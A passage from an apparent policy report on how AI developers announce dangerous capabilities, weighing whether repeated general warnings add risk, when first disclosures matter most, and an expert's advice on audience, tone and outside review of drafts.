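Another objection, that this care comes too late because everyone has already heard that AI could help make weapons, is largely right for the most general statements. The hoax figures and the quiet after 2001 suggest that repeating a famous warning adds little interest. In cryptography, too, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) described the general danger in September, three months before the official announcements. The announcements added the news that someone had found weaknesses, from which a rival can infer that a search is likely to succeed.

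But if one more general warning does little harm, it probably does little good either. A legislator who has repeatedly heard that AI might cause a pandemic learns nothing new from hearing it again. In the break-even model, such a warning hardly changes the number of attempts or the harm from each. New information can change both, so developers should be most careful when they announce the first model to pass a higher threshold or first mention an unfamiliar danger in public, as with mirror life.

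Expert 9 generally favours publicity but would still choose the audience and tone carefully. Talking to policymakers and scientists is different from writing a newspaper opinion piece, and a measured account that points towards a solution is less likely to provoke an overreaction. Expert 9 would also involve ethicists and policy specialists as well as the researchers who made the discovery. For an AI company, that means asking a hospital planner or a DNA supplier to read the draft before publication and say what they would do differently because of it.
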